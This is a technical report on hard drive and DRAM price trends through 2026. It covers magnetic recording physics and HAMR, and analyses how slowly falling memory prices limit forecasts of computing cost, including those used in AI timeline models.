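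More than 220 companies have made hard drives since 1956, and only Seagate, Western Digital and Toshiba remain. The first two supply about 80% of the market. Backblaze considers it impossible to say what drives would have cost without the mergers. As with DRAM, having fewer companies reduces the pressure to cut prices. But sales have fallen by four fifths, so if a dozen makers had survived, each would have had far less revenue to spend on research.

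The change in customers has also made the consumer prices recorded by McCallum and Stanford's DAM project less representative. In the 1990s most drives sold were similar to consumer drives, but now most go to data centres under contract.

### The price rises of 2026

Contract prices for hard drives had risen for five consecutive quarters by June 2026, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TechNews' *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (2026). Makers were supplying data centres first, leaving too few ordinary drives for other buyers, including Chinese PC companies whose demand was strong. Gamereactor's *Hard drive supply shortages will get even worse* reports a 10% increase in the second quarter, although the figure is second-hand.

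A 30-terabyte hard drive cost $495 in the third quarter of 2025 and $1,216 in August 2026, about 2.5 times as much, according to a VDURA index reported in Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs*. Buyers without a long-term supply contract pay spot prices, according to the same article. VDURA sells storage systems that combine disks and flash, so it has an interest in how buyers compare the two, and it has revised its past flash prices once.

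Other records suggest that prices at least doubled. *Niall's virtual diary archives* (Douglas, 2026), which has compared storage prices every June since 2012, reported that hard drives more than doubled in price in the year to June 2026, returning to 2020 levels after inflation. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) also reported a doubling in September, and *Why are hard drives so expensive right now?* (Bishop, 2026) reported that prices were still high at the end of October.

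A doubling in price undoes almost seven years of decline at 10% a year, but would have undone less than a year and a half at the old rate of 39%. It also lowers the average rate of decline for any period ending in 2026. If the cheapest drive now costs about two cents per gigabyte, twice its price in mid-2025, the average decline since September 2011 is only 5% a year.

Scarcity explains the increase better than production costs do. Seagate's chief commercial officer, Ban-Seng Teh, said that more expensive DRAM had raised the company's costs, but that Seagate uses relatively little of it. Tom's Hardware's *Seagate CCO says storage price hikes are ‘the new normal’* also reports his estimate that demand for storage is growing by around 25% a year, while Seagate had expected less than 20%. If density grows by 8% a year, manufacturers must make about 16% more platters each year to meet that demand.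 Yet they have added little manufacturing capacity in a decade, according to a report that Rosenthal quotes.

Gamereactor cites analysts who expect supply to improve in 2027. That looks optimistic for buyers without contracts, because Seagate and Western Digital have told investors they have already sold their nearline output through 2027. But customers can still change their orders, and a fall in AI spending would leave manufacturers with drives to sell. Teh, whose company benefits from high prices, called them "the new normal" but said it was hard to tell whether they would last forever.

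### Why flash has not replaced disks

David Rosenthal, a computer scientist who writes about long-term data storage, argues that flash remains too expensive for most data, despite years of predictions that it would become as cheap as hard drives and replace them. He cites Dave Landsman of Western Digital, who claims that flash drives cost six times as much per bit as hard drives and will continue to do so. Landsman also says that 81% of the capacity installed in data centres is on disk.

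Western Digital sells hard drives, so its forecast may be biased, but other estimates from before the shortage are similar. VDURA's prices for the third quarter of 2025 give a ratio of seven. Another writer whom Rosenthal quotes says even QLC flash, a cheaper type that stores four bits per cell, costs at least four times as much as disk.

The shortage then widened the gap. The price of a 30-terabyte flash drive rose from $3,460 to $22,600 in about a year, according to VDURA, while the price of a hard drive of the same capacity rose much less. By August 2026 flash cost 18.6 times as much per terabyte as hard drives, down from a peak of 23.2 times earlier in the year. Much of the increase in this ratio could disappear when the shortage eases, so the earlier ratio of six or seven is a better basis for a long-term forecast.

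Flash could close the gap if it kept getting cheaper faster than disks. If flash prices fell by 21% a year, the fastest rate that growth in flash capacity would support at constant wafer costs, and disk prices continued to fall by 10%, the ratio between them would shrink by 12% a year. Flash would then need about 14 years to go from six times the price of disk to the same price. Rosenthal reports that flash density has been growing much faster than disk density, yet the relative costs of the two were roughly stable in IBM's latest data.

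Shipment volume, as well as price, keeps flash from replacing hard drives. In IBM's data, the flash drives shipped held about 30% as many bits as the hard drives. To replace disks completely, flash makers would have to ship more than four times as many bits in drives as they do now, even if demand stopped growing. Western Digital projects that both markets will grow by just over 20% a year, which would leave their shares about the same.

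Rosenthal also points to a large amount of data that suits neither flash nor offline storage. AI companies keep old training data and earlier versions of their models in case they need to retrain a model or return to an earlier version. They may need this data too quickly to store it offline, but they don't read it often enough to justify the price of flash.

Flash doesn't save enough energy to change the comparison either, according to a study by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University that Rosenthal describes. Per terabyte, racks of flash drives in Microsoft's data centres caused about four times the operating emissions and about ten times the manufacturing emissions of racks of hard drives. Flash can still be worth the extra money for data that people use constantly, but its speed brings little benefit for data that mostly sits unread.

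## The magnetic limit on hard drive density

The price of hard drive storage began falling more slowly when makers could no longer shrink the magnetic bits at the old rate. If the metal particles that make up a bit are too small, the warmth of a running drive can reverse their magnetisation. A metal whose magnetisation is harder to reverse withstands the heat, but it is also harder to write on. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), which Seagate put into volume production in 2024, heats the metal with a laser during writing so that its magnetisation is easier to change. HAMR has raised the density of the best drives, but so far it hasn't reduced the price per terabyte.

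### Why a bit needs many grains

The recording layer is a metal film 15–20 nanometres thick, made of separate crystals called grains. Grains shrank from about 20 to about 9 nanometres across in the decade before 2012, according to *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (Plumer, van Ek and Cain, 2012). Thin non-magnetic boundaries isolate the grains, so each can be magnetised in either of two directions regardless of its neighbours. To write a bit, the head magnetises a small rectangle of grains in the same direction. The read sensor detects where the direction changes along the track.

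Because the grains have irregular shapes, the edge of a bit zigzags around whole grains, which blurs its position. The more grains a bit contains, the better these irregularities average out. According to Plumer and colleagues, the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of grains. The random variation is about 10% of the signal with 100 grains per bit and about 32% with 10.

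Makers have already used up most of this margin. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) says that the number of grains per bit fell from thousands in early drives to about 20, close to the practical limit for reading. *Impact of intergrain spin transfer torques due to huge thermal gradients* (2017) puts the number of grains per bit at about 10. Smaller bits therefore require smaller grains.

At a density of 1 terabit per square inch, each bit occupies 645 square nanometres, which Seagate draws as a rectangle of 51 by 13 nanometres. If ten grains share that area, each grain is about 8 nanometres across, including its boundary. At 3 terabits per square inch, each grain could be only 4.6 nanometres across.

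### How long a grain keeps its direction

A grain's magnetisation prefers to lie along one axis of the crystal, pointing one way or the other. To reverse, it has to cross an energy barrier equal to K × V, where K is the material's magnetic stiffness (physicists call it anisotropy) and V is the grain's volume. Heat constantly jostles the grain with a typical energy of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. The chance that one jostle carries the grain over the barrier is about exp(−KV/kT), and the grain gets a new jostle every t0, or roughly once a nanosecond. Dividing the time per attempt by the chance of success gives the typical time before the grain flips:

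**t = t0 × exp(KV / kT)**

| KV/kT | Typical time before a grain flips (t0 = 1 nanosecond) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 72 seconds |
| 30 | 3 hours |
| 35 | 18 days |
| 40 | 7.5 years |
| 50 | 164,000 years |
| 60 | 3.6 billion years |

A grain keeps its magnetic direction for about seven years if the energy needed to flip it is 40 times the thermal energy. If the grain loses a quarter of its volume, that ratio drops to 30 and the grain flips within hours. In a film of constant thickness, the grain only has to get 13% narrower for that to happen. DRAM has a similar problem with its capacitors, which must hold a minimum charge however small the cell gets.

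In practice, designers need a ratio well above 40. With a typical time of 7.5 years, 12% of the grains would flip in the first year. t0 is also uncertain. Plumer and colleagues give a range that goes down to a thousandth of a nanosecond, which would shorten the typical time from 7.5 years to less than three days. Grains also vary in size, so a disk with an average ratio of 60 contains some grains at 40.

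Plumer and colleagues therefore require a ratio of about 60 at a drive's operating temperature of 340 kelvin (67 °C). *Thermally induced error* (2011) uses the same threshold for data that must last ten years, and *Graphene Overcoats for Ultra-High Storage Density Magnetic Media* (2019) gives a range of 40 to 60.

### Why a stiffer material doesn't solve the problem

A maker can shrink the grain and keep the ratio at 60 by using a stiffer material. If the grain's volume falls to a quarter, K has to be four times as high. But the head has to overcome that stiffness to write. The field required is roughly proportional to K, so it would also have to be about four times as strong.

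The strength of a write head's field depends on how strongly its tip can be magnetised. During the 1990s, manufacturers raised this limit from 1.0 tesla to 2.4 tesla by moving from a nickel-iron alloy to cobalt-iron. Plumer and colleagues report that no stronger material suits a write head, and that redesigning the head brings only modest gains. They expected future disks to need a field of about 5 tesla.

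A clean signal requires small grains, but small grains are stable only in a material whose magnetization is hard to reverse, and writing to such a material takes a stronger field than any head can produce. Engineers call this the magnetic recording trilemma.

### Perpendicular recording and shingled tracks

Until 2005, the grains in a hard drive were magnetised along the surface of the disk. In perpendicular recording, they are magnetised up or down. A layer of magnetically soft material under the grains acts as part of the write head, so the grains sit inside the gap of the magnet, where the field is much stronger. Neighbouring bits also help to stabilise each other, whereas in the old arrangement they pushed each other towards flipping.

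Plumer and colleagues report that this raised density from 130 to 520 gigabits per square inch in under four years. Makers had to redesign the disk and the head, but customers did not have to change anything. The stronger field allowed only one move to a stiffer material, however, and by 2012 the same conflict had returned.

Shingled recording raises density without smaller grains. A write head makes a wider track than the read sensor needs, so the drive lets each new track cover part of the one before, like tiles on a roof, leaving a strip wide enough to read. However, changing any data means rewriting an entire zone of overlapping tracks (Blocks & Files, *Western Digital blows hard disk drive future wide open*, 2026).

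The gain from shingling varies by maker. Western Digital's largest drive holds 30 terabytes with ordinary tracks and 40 with shingled ones, a third more. Toshiba gets 30 to 34 terabytes from a platform that holds 28 without shingling, according to Tom's Hardware. Customers have to change their software and storage systems to avoid constant rewriting, which has limited the use of shingled drives.

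### Helium, more platters and energy assistance

Makers have also fitted more platters into the same case. From 2013 they filled some drives with helium, which is about a seventh as dense as air. The platters meet less drag and vibrate less, so they can be thinner and closer together. The case has to stay sealed for the life of the drive to keep the helium in.

The largest drives grew from 10 terabytes in 2016 to 20 in 2021, while Tom's Hardware reports that the number of platters rose from seven to nine. Capacity per platter therefore grew by a factor of 1.56, or about 9% a year, and the added platters account for the remaining factor of 1.29.

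Other designs add energy during writing so that an ordinary magnetic field can reverse grains that would otherwise resist it. Toshiba uses microwaves, which make the magnetisation wobble so that it is easier to reverse. Western Digital uses a method it calls ePMR to make the write signal more effective. These methods work with familiar disks and heads, so they carry less risk than HAMR. But the first drives to use them held no more than 20 terabytes and were barely denser than ordinary drives.

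Western Digital has since increased the capacity of ePMR drives further than that start suggested. It plans to reach 60 terabytes by using parts of its HAMR design, though it hasn't explained how.

### How HAMR works

HAMR uses grains of iron-platinum. *The effect of adding magnetic oxide as grain boundary for HAMR* (2018) puts their stiffness at over 7 × 10⁷ ergs per cubic centimetre, or 7 million joules per cubic metre. An ordinary grain 9 nanometres wide and 15 tall reaches a ratio of 60 at 340 kelvin with a stiffness of about 300,000 joules per cubic metre. An iron-platinum grain needs a twenty-fourth of that volume to reach the same ratio, which is a cube 3.4 nanometres on a side.

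No head could write on such a grain at room temperature. But every magnetic material loses its magnetic order above its Curie temperature, and its resistance to magnetic reversal drops steeply as it nears that temperature. *Breaking the thermally induced write error in heat assisted recording* (2013) uses 750 kelvin (477 °C) as the Curie temperature of iron-platinum. At 746 kelvin, a field of about 1.6 tesla is enough to reverse the grain's magnetization, and a 2.4-tesla head can supply that.

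The drive writes a bit as follows:

1. A laser in the head shines on a tiny metal antenna called a near-field transducer. The antenna concentrates the light into a spot less than 50 nanometres wide, much smaller than a lens could focus it.
2. The spot heats the grains beneath it to about their Curie temperature.
3. The disk moves on, and the head applies its field while the grains cool.
4. The grains stiffen again and keep the direction of the field.

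At the disk speeds that Plumer and colleagues give, a point on the surface crosses a 50-nanometre spot in two to three nanoseconds.

Heating can also cause errors. *Influence of the Finite-size Effects on the Curie Temperature of L10-FePt* (2022) explains that smaller iron-platinum grains have a more variable Curie temperature. At the edge of the hot spot, the head therefore writes on some grains and misses others at the same temperature, which makes the edge of the bit rougher. Because grains always vary somewhat in size, makers can't remove this effect completely.

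A hot grain can also freeze in the wrong direction. In a simple model with two directions, the odds of the right one are exp(2mB/kT) to 1, where B is the field and m is the grain's magnetic moment, which is proportional to its volume. With an illustrative value of 5 for 2mB/kT, about one grain in 150 points the wrong way, and halving the volume raises this to one in 13. For this reason, *Thermally induced error* argues that writing reliably at high temperature, rather than keeping data stable afterwards, sets the ultimate limit on density.

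### Why HAMR took more than 20 years

Seagate demonstrated HAMR 23 years before customers began to deploy it, according to *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead*. The principle was sound, but the parts had to last for years in a drive. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* listed the main challenges as developing a durable antenna, a stiff recording material with low noise, and a surface that could withstand the heat. Tom's Hardware blames similar problems for the delays between 2020 and 2023: unreliable antennas, iron-platinum that wore out under repeated heating, and low manufacturing yields.

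The laser that heats the grains also heats the disk's protective coating, a carbon film a few nanometres thick. *Graphene Overcoats for Ultra-High Storage Density Magnetic Media* describes concern that the film would break down, although some denser forms of carbon held up well in tests.

HAMR drives also contain more expensive parts. Aluminium platters can deform in the heat, so makers use glass. Western Digital's *The HAMR Future* lists 11 glass disks and 22 heads with lasers and optics as the extra costs of the company's design. Western Digital considers HAMR worth the cost and the added risk of failure only at capacities of about 40 terabytes or more.

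Seagate's *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (2026) claims that the company's HAMR drives fail less often in customers' data centres than it had targeted. Seagate had then been shipping the drives in volume for little more than 15 months, and data centres keep drives for several years, so wear could cause more failures later.

### The density record

| Year | Areal density of the best drives (gigabits per square inch) | Growth per year since the row above |
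|---|---|---|
| About 1990 | 0.1 | – |
| 2005 | 110 | 60% |
| About 2010 | 520 | 36% |
| 2021 | 1,100–1,200 | 7% |
| 2026 | about 2,100 (Seagate, estimated) | 13% |

The estimate for 2026 assumes that density has grown in proportion to capacity per platter, which rose to 4 terabytes from 2.2 terabytes in 2021, when density was 1,100–1,200 gigabits per square inch. HAMR therefore seems to have sped up growth at the leading edge, though growth remains far slower than it once was. The 8% a year that IBM's researchers measured mostly describes the period before HAMR, because their data included a HAMR drive but ended before customers had installed many.

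The three makers' largest drives differ considerably:

| Drive, 2026 | Platters | Terabytes per platter | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba, 28 TB | 11 | 2.5 | Microwave-assisted |
| Toshiba, 34 TB (samples) | 11 | 3.1 | Microwave-assisted, shingled |
| Western Digital, 40 TB | 11 | 3.6 | ePMR, shingled |
| Seagate, 44 TB | 10 | 4.4 | HAMR, probably shingled |

Seagate's 44-terabyte drive went into production at two large cloud companies in early 2026 (Blocks & Files, *Seagate HAMRs out production deal for 44TB Mozaic4+ drives with hyperscaler*, 2026). Its chief executive said on 27 October that shipments to both were still increasing (鲍, *希捷电话会*, 2026). Seagate expects HAMR to make up about half of its nearline capacity shipments by the end of 2026. Drives with 4 terabytes per platter should account for about half of that HAMR capacity, or a quarter of the total.

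Western Digital expects to start shipping HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027. It plans to have customers test a second generation later that year, with 5 terabytes on each of 11 platters, according to 鲍 in *西部数据电话会*. For now it relies on the 40-terabyte ePMR drive, which it expects to make up half of its nearline shipments by early 2027. Toshiba is aiming for about 40 terabytes around 2027 and doesn't plan high-volume HAMR drives until late in the decade.

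### Past promises and the 100-terabyte drive

HAMR reached the market years later than its early roadmaps predicted. From about 2016, Seagate repeatedly said that high-volume production would begin the next year. It then planned to ship 20-terabyte HAMR drives in volume around 2020. HAMR drives first reached volume production in 2024, with capacities of 30 terabytes or more. Drive makers had also expected heat-assisted or microwave-assisted recording to make 50-terabyte drives possible by the mid-2020s. Seagate now plans to send its first 50-terabyte drives to customers for testing in late 2027.

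Forecasts have been more accurate since HAMR went into production. When Seagate launched its 3-terabyte platters in January 2024, it promised 4-terabyte and then 5-terabyte platters "in the coming years", and the 4-terabyte platters arrived two years later. Western Digital planned volume production of its 40-terabyte drive for the second half of 2026 and met that schedule.

Laboratory demonstrations are a weaker guide to when products will arrive than they used to be. Plumer and colleagues wrote in 2012 that products typically followed demonstrations by about two years. But *Hard Disk Unexpectedly Not Dead* cites IBM data showing that the density on sale in 2025 had been demonstrated in 2012, 13 years earlier. Seagate has now demonstrated 8 terabytes per platter in the laboratory. A two-year gap would put that density in products by 2028, but Tom's Hardware reports that Seagate plans drives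 of 80 terabytes or more for 2031.

Seagate once expected to make 100-terabyte drives by 2030 but now plans to take longer. Going from 4.4 terabytes per platter in 2026 to 8 in 2031 requires growth of 13% a year, about the same as over the past five years.

Western Digital has a more ambitious plan, which TechRadar's *Now that's a mega drive* lists as 60-terabyte drives in 2028 and 100-terabyte drives in 2029. A 100-terabyte drive would need 7.1 terabytes per platter with the 14 platters Western Digital plans to use, compared with 10 in Seagate's ten-platter design. Western Digital would still have to increase capacity per platter by 25% a year from 2026, but it cites a research consortium's projection of about 20% a year for the industry with HAMR. The 2029 date looks optimistic, given how HAMR's earlier dates slipped.

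Grain size also makes 10 terabytes per platter difficult. That capacity requires about 5 terabits per square inch, by the same estimate as in the density table, which leaves 129 square nanometres for each bit. If ten grains share that area, each has a square 3.6 nanometres wide, including its boundary. The smallest stable cube of iron-platinum is 3.4 nanometres wide, which leaves only 0.2 nanometres for the boundary. Taller grains could be narrower, but according to Seagate's slides, very small grains lose some of their stiffness.

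One alternative is to arrange the grains in a regular pattern, so that each bit needs fewer of them. Bit-patterned disks take this furthest by storing each bit on a single magnetic island. *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) estimates a limit of 2–3 terabits per square inch for such disks without heat-assisted writing, and cites estimates of 4–20 with it. *Heat assisted magnetic recording of bit patterned media beyond 10 Tb/in²* (2015) argues that 10 terabits or more per square inch is possible under the right conditions.

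But patterned disks are hard to use and to make. Plumer and colleagues note that the head has to reverse its field exactly as an island passes, despite small variations in the disk's speed and the islands' positions. Seagate says that even a regular arrangement of grains still needs a cheap manufacturing process. Western Digital expects to need regular or patterned grains for the drives of 140 terabytes or more that it has planned for the 2030s.

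Larger drives also take longer to read. Most nearline drives transfer 250–275 megabytes per second. At 275, reading a full 10-terabyte drive takes 10 hours, and a 100-terabyte drive would take more than four days. Western Digital is developing drives that use several heads at once, initially to double the speed. Without such changes, a dollar would buy more capacity, but reading a full drive would take proportionally longer as its capacity grew.

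### Does HAMR make a terabyte cheaper?

HAMR saves money only if the extra capacity outweighs the added cost of the disks and heads. With the invented costs from the previous section ($60 for the fixed parts and $12 for each platter with its heads), Western Digital's 40-terabyte drive with 11 ordinary platters costs $192, or $4.80 per terabyte. A 44-terabyte HAMR drive with ten platters costs the same per terabyte if each platter with its heads costs $15.12, so HAMR can add up to 26% to the cost of a platter and still break even. In a 50-terabyte drive with ten platters, it can add up to 50%. This is consistent with Western Digital's view that HAMR pays off only in very large drives.

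Seagate claimed a 25% lower cost per terabyte for its HAMR drives in a press release reposted by TechPowerUp. It also claimed 300% more capacity in the same space, so the comparison is with a drive of much lower capacity. Any higher-capacity drive would bring part of that saving, even without HAMR.

Seagate's accounts are better evidence. *Seagate HAMRing customers* (Mellor, 2026) reports that Seagate's revenue in the June quarter of 2026 was 47% higher than a year earlier and that it shipped 34% more capacity. Multiplying revenue per terabyte by one minus the gross margin gives an approximate production cost per terabyte.

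| Quarter ending | Revenue per terabyte | Gross margin | Production cost per terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $15.00 | 37.4% | $9.40 |
| June 2026 | $16.50 | 52.3% | $7.90 |
| September 2026 | $19.20 | about 57% | about $8.30 |

In the year to June 2026, Seagate's cost per terabyte fell by about 16% while buyers paid 10% more. HAMR's share of shipments was growing, so the figures fit the claim that HAMR reduces costs. But they cover all of Seagate's products, and larger conventional drives also lower the average cost.

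The fall in cost may already have slowed. The September figure is slightly higher than June's, though the two margins may use different accounting rules. On the October call, an analyst said the decline in cost per terabyte had slowed from 15% to mid-single digits. Seagate's finance chief blamed more expensive parts from outside suppliers and said the parts Seagate makes itself were still getting cheaper.

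Buyers have received little of the saving. An analyst quoted in Blocks & Files' *Seagate profits surge as cloud giants snap up HAMR drives* said that Seagate's first large HAMR customer received only a temporary discount. Western Digital's finance chief said the company would not discount HAMR drives. Western Digital's average price per terabyte rose 28% in the year to autumn 2026, before it had shipped HAMR drives in volume, so the increase came from the shortage rather than the cost of HAMR.

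Both companies say they will meet demand by raising density rather than building more drives, and Seagate has already allocated most of its nearline supply through 2028. If Seagate's production cost per terabyte stayed at $8.30 and its margin returned to its June 2025 level, its price per terabyte would fall by 31%. After that, density growth of 13% a year would lower the price by about 11% a year, provided that the platters, heads and other parts of a drive cost no more to make.

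## Extrapolating the cost of computing when memory lags

A forecast that applies one price trend to whole computers assumes that memory gets cheaper as fast as processors do. If memory gets cheaper more slowly, the price of the whole machine eventually falls at close to memory's rate. So far, designers have delayed this by using less memory for each calculation.

### How forecasters have treated memory

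For decades it was reasonable to assume that memory would keep pace. In an AI Impacts article on DRAM prices, Bergal (2020) gives long-run doubling times of 1.5 and 1.7 years for the amount of memory a dollar buys, which is close to Moore's law.

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil charted memory, disks and computation separately rather than assuming a common rate. For example, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm* plots calculations per second per $1,000, and *Magnetic Data Storage, Bits per Dollar* plots disks. But he expected growth to stay exponential in all of them, and wrote that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber checked this claim against price data in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*. They found that computations per dollar were still growing exponentially,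 but price declines for DRAM and SRAM had slowed and hard drive prices had gone flat. They attributed the flat hard drive prices to the Thai floods, though later prices show that the floods explain only a small part of the slowdown.

To estimate when a computer could simulate a human brain in detail, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, fitted separate price trends for memory, disks and processing, mostly using McCallum's price lists. Memory prices fell tenfold every 4.8 years (38% a year) and disk prices every 3.5 years (48% a year). Processing prices fell tenfold every 3.7 to 6.4 years (46% to 30% a year), depending on whether the trend was fitted to supercomputers or ordinary computers.

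One of Sandberg and Bostrom's models has a million billion connections between neurons, at 8 bytes each, so it needs 8,000 terabytes of memory. They expected $1 million to buy that much by 2019, or 12.5 cents per gigabyte. The cheapest offer McCallum listed for July 2019 was $2.81 per gigabyte, about 22 times as much. Extrapolating memory prices at a separate rate did not help, because that rate changed.

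The error also affects which part of the computer would delay the project. Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing power would be a harder problem than memory. They expected $1 million to buy enough processing power for this model by 2019 on the supercomputer trend, or by 2042 on the trend for ordinary computers. Memory got 8% cheaper a year from 2012 to 2022. If its price falls at that rate from the 2019 level, $1 million won't buy 8,000 terabytes until about 2056.

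Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, assumed the opposite, that memory and processing would keep getting cheaper at similar rates. She was supplying numbers for a book by the economist Robin Hanson about a society of simulated minds. A mind that runs at half speed needs half the processing but the same memory, so slowing it down saves money only until memory becomes the main cost. The slowest minds should therefore run at about the speed where the two costs are equal. Hanson's middle estimate of this speed was a ten-billionth of human speed.

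If processing gets 30% cheaper a year and memory only 10%, that speed rises 12-fold in a decade and about 1,900-fold in thirty years. Hanson's range ran from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, so his middle estimate would still fall within it after a 1,900-fold rise.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines, which estimates when someone could afford to train an AI system powerful enough to transform the world, uses a single price for computation. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra assumed that computation per dollar would double every 2.5 years, a price fall of 24% a year, and level off after a millionfold improvement by 2100. She also sketched how a 144-fold improvement could come about in roughly 20 years:

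- a factor of 3 from better transistors
- a factor of 6 from chips designed for deep learning
- a factor of 2 from each of three kinds of saving, such as spreading research costs over more years

Cotra's model does not include memory as a separate item. She thought the price forecast was probably the least informed part of the model. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later forecast of the same kind, also has one input for hardware price-performance.

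A single rate can fairly describe past computing costs because the price of an AI chip includes its memory. Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years lies between the two that Epoch AI measured, 2.07 years for GPUs popular with machine-learning researchers and 2.95 years for the top GPUs of each period. A single rate is less reliable as a forecast, because the combined rate slows as the component that improves more slowly takes up more of the cost.

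Slow memory can also reduce how much useful computation a dollar buys, even if the chip's price stays the same. Cotra assumed that a training run would achieve about a third of a chip's peak speed. If memory can't deliver data fast enough, that fraction falls.

### Testing the old DRAM trend

In February 2012, DRAM cost $5 per gigabyte and its price had been falling 36% a year for decades. A forecaster who extended that trend to November 2022, 10.75 years later, would have predicted

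**$5 × 0.64^10.75 = $0.041**

The actual price was $2.15, or 52 times as high.

The forecast is also far too low with other start and end dates. Extrapolating from February 2010, when McCallum's cheapest offer was about $20, gives 7 cents for November 2022, and the actual price was more than 30 times as high. Extending the forecast from 2012 to April 2025 increases the error to more than 100-fold. The predicted price for that month is 1.4 cents, while the last offer in the price list in Ma and Patterson's appendix is $1.57.

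A forecaster in 2012 could have predicted part of this. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a 2011 textbook by Hennessy and Patterson, which says that the capacity of new DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, but only doubled every two years from 1998. From 2006 to 2010 capacity doubled only once. If it had kept doubling every four years at a constant cost per chip, the price per gigabyte would have fallen 16% a year, to 78 cents by November 2022. The actual price was 2.8 times that, a much smaller error than from extending the price trend.

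### How large an error to expect

Doyne Farmer and François Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, proposed a way to attach an error range to a forecast of this kind. They treat the logarithm of a price as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by an average amount plus a random shock, and later prices start from wherever the shock left it. In the simplest version, the standard error of a forecast τ years ahead is

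**σ × √(τ + τ²/m)**

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from the shocks still to come. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which adds up every year and so matters more at long horizons.

McCallum's prices nearest to February of each year from 2000 to 2012 give twelve yearly changes. Prices fell by an average of 38% a year, close to the long-run rate, and σ is about 0.61 in natural logs. In a typical year, the price was therefore almost a factor of two above or below the price the trend would have given.

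| Years ahead | 95% range around the forecast, in either direction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5-fold |
| 5 | 24-fold |
| 10.75 | about 220-fold |

The method's forecast for November 2022 is 4.1 cents, with a range from a fiftieth of a cent to about $9. The range includes the actual price of $2.15, but only because it is so wide that it barely constrains the forecast. Its upper end is higher than the 2012 price, so the method couldn't rule out that memory would become more expensive.

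The result also depends on how volatile past prices were. With σ at 0.3 instead of 0.61, the range would have been 14-fold and the forecast would have failed. DRAM's booms and busts made the range wide, but they don't show whether capacitors can keep shrinking. A technology with equally volatile prices and decades of easy progress ahead would have had the same range.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Béla Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies by fitting each rule to the early part of a price record and comparing its predictions with the later part. Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage whenever cumulative production doubles, gave the best forecasts. A rule that assumes a constant annual decline was nearly as accurate.

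Their typical error grew only slowly with the length of the forecast, so a 52-fold error after eleven years would have been an extreme outlier. An average over many technologies is a poor guide to a technology that is running into a physical limit. Wright's law might have reduced the error if memory production had also slowed, but it has no term for how hard the next improvement is to make.

### A cost model with two parts

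Suppose that logic and memory each make up half the cost of a computer, and that every operation always needs the same number of bytes of memory. Logic gets 30% cheaper a year and memory 10%. The cost of an operation after t years, relative to its cost today, is

**L × (1 − a)^t + M × (1 − b)^t**

where L and M are the starting shares of logic and memory, and a and b are their annual price declines. After ten years this comes to 0.5 × 0.028 + 0.5 × 0.349, or 0.188. An operation is about 5 times cheaper, although logic alone is 35 times cheaper.

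| Years | Logic alone | Whole computer | Memory's share of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.0 times cheaper | 1.5 times cheaper | 62% |
| 5 | 5.9 times cheaper | 2.6 times cheaper | 78% |
| 10 | 35 times cheaper | 5.3 times cheaper | 93% |
| 20 | 1,250 times cheaper | 16 times cheaper | 99% |

The cost of the whole computer falls 20% in the first year, the average of the two rates. In the tenth year it falls only 12%, and the annual decline keeps slowing toward memory's 10%. Someone who extended the trend from the first two or three years would predict costs that are too low, even though they measured the trend correctly.

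The next table shows how the result after ten years depends on the assumptions.

| Memory's starting share | Logic's annual decline | Memory's annual decline | Whole computer after ten years | Memory's final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 10% | 10.8 times cheaper | 76% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 5.3 times cheaper | 93% |
| 63% | 30% | 10% | 4.3 times cheaper | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% | 5.7 times cheaper | 99.7% |
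| 50% | 25% | 8% | 4.1 times cheaper | 89% |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 14.7 times cheaper | 79% |
| 50% | 30% | 0% | 1.9 times cheaper | 97% |

Faster progress in logic would hardly reduce the computer's cost further. Even if logic were free, the computer would be only 5.7 times cheaper after ten years, because memory alone would cost 0.5 × 0.349, or 17% of what the whole computer costs today. How fast memory gets cheaper matters far more. Doubling that rate from 10% to 20% a year would cut the computer's cost after ten years by almost a factor of three.

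A starting share of half is realistic. *The Kernel's Write* cites reports from Microsoft Azure and Meta that DRAM makes up over half the cost of their servers. In AI chips, HBM rose from 52% of component spending in early 2024 to 63% by the end of 2025. Component spending grew by $30 billion from 2024 to 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that HBM accounted for roughly $20 billion of that increase.

With a starting share of 52%, the model predicts a memory share of 63% after seven quarters, the same as Epoch AI found. The match is partly luck, because HBM's price probably rose during those years instead of falling 10% a year, and spending on packaging and other parts does not follow the price of logic.

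In the model, if the 144-fold improvement in Cotra's sketch applied to only half the starting cost, and the other half was memory that got 10% cheaper a year, computation would be about 16 times cheaper after 20 years. If memory were 20% of the starting cost, computation would be about 33 times cheaper.

A shortage such as the one in 2026 changes the starting point for a forecast. If memory is half the cost of a computer and its price rises fivefold, the computer costs three times as much and memory's share rises to 83%. A forecast that starts from these prices should allow for part of the increase to reverse, and memory's share before the shortage is probably a better starting point for the long run.

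### Does each operation need a fixed amount of memory?

The model's weakest assumption is that bytes per operation stay fixed. According to Ma and Patterson, the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at 64-bit arithmetic rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. Bandwidth per operation therefore fell by about four-fifths, or 14% a year.

If the amount of memory that buyers need per operation fell at the same rate, the cost of memory per operation would fall by 23% a year instead of 10%. After ten years the computer would cost a twentieth of what it did at the start, instead of a fifth, and memory would make up 72% of its cost.

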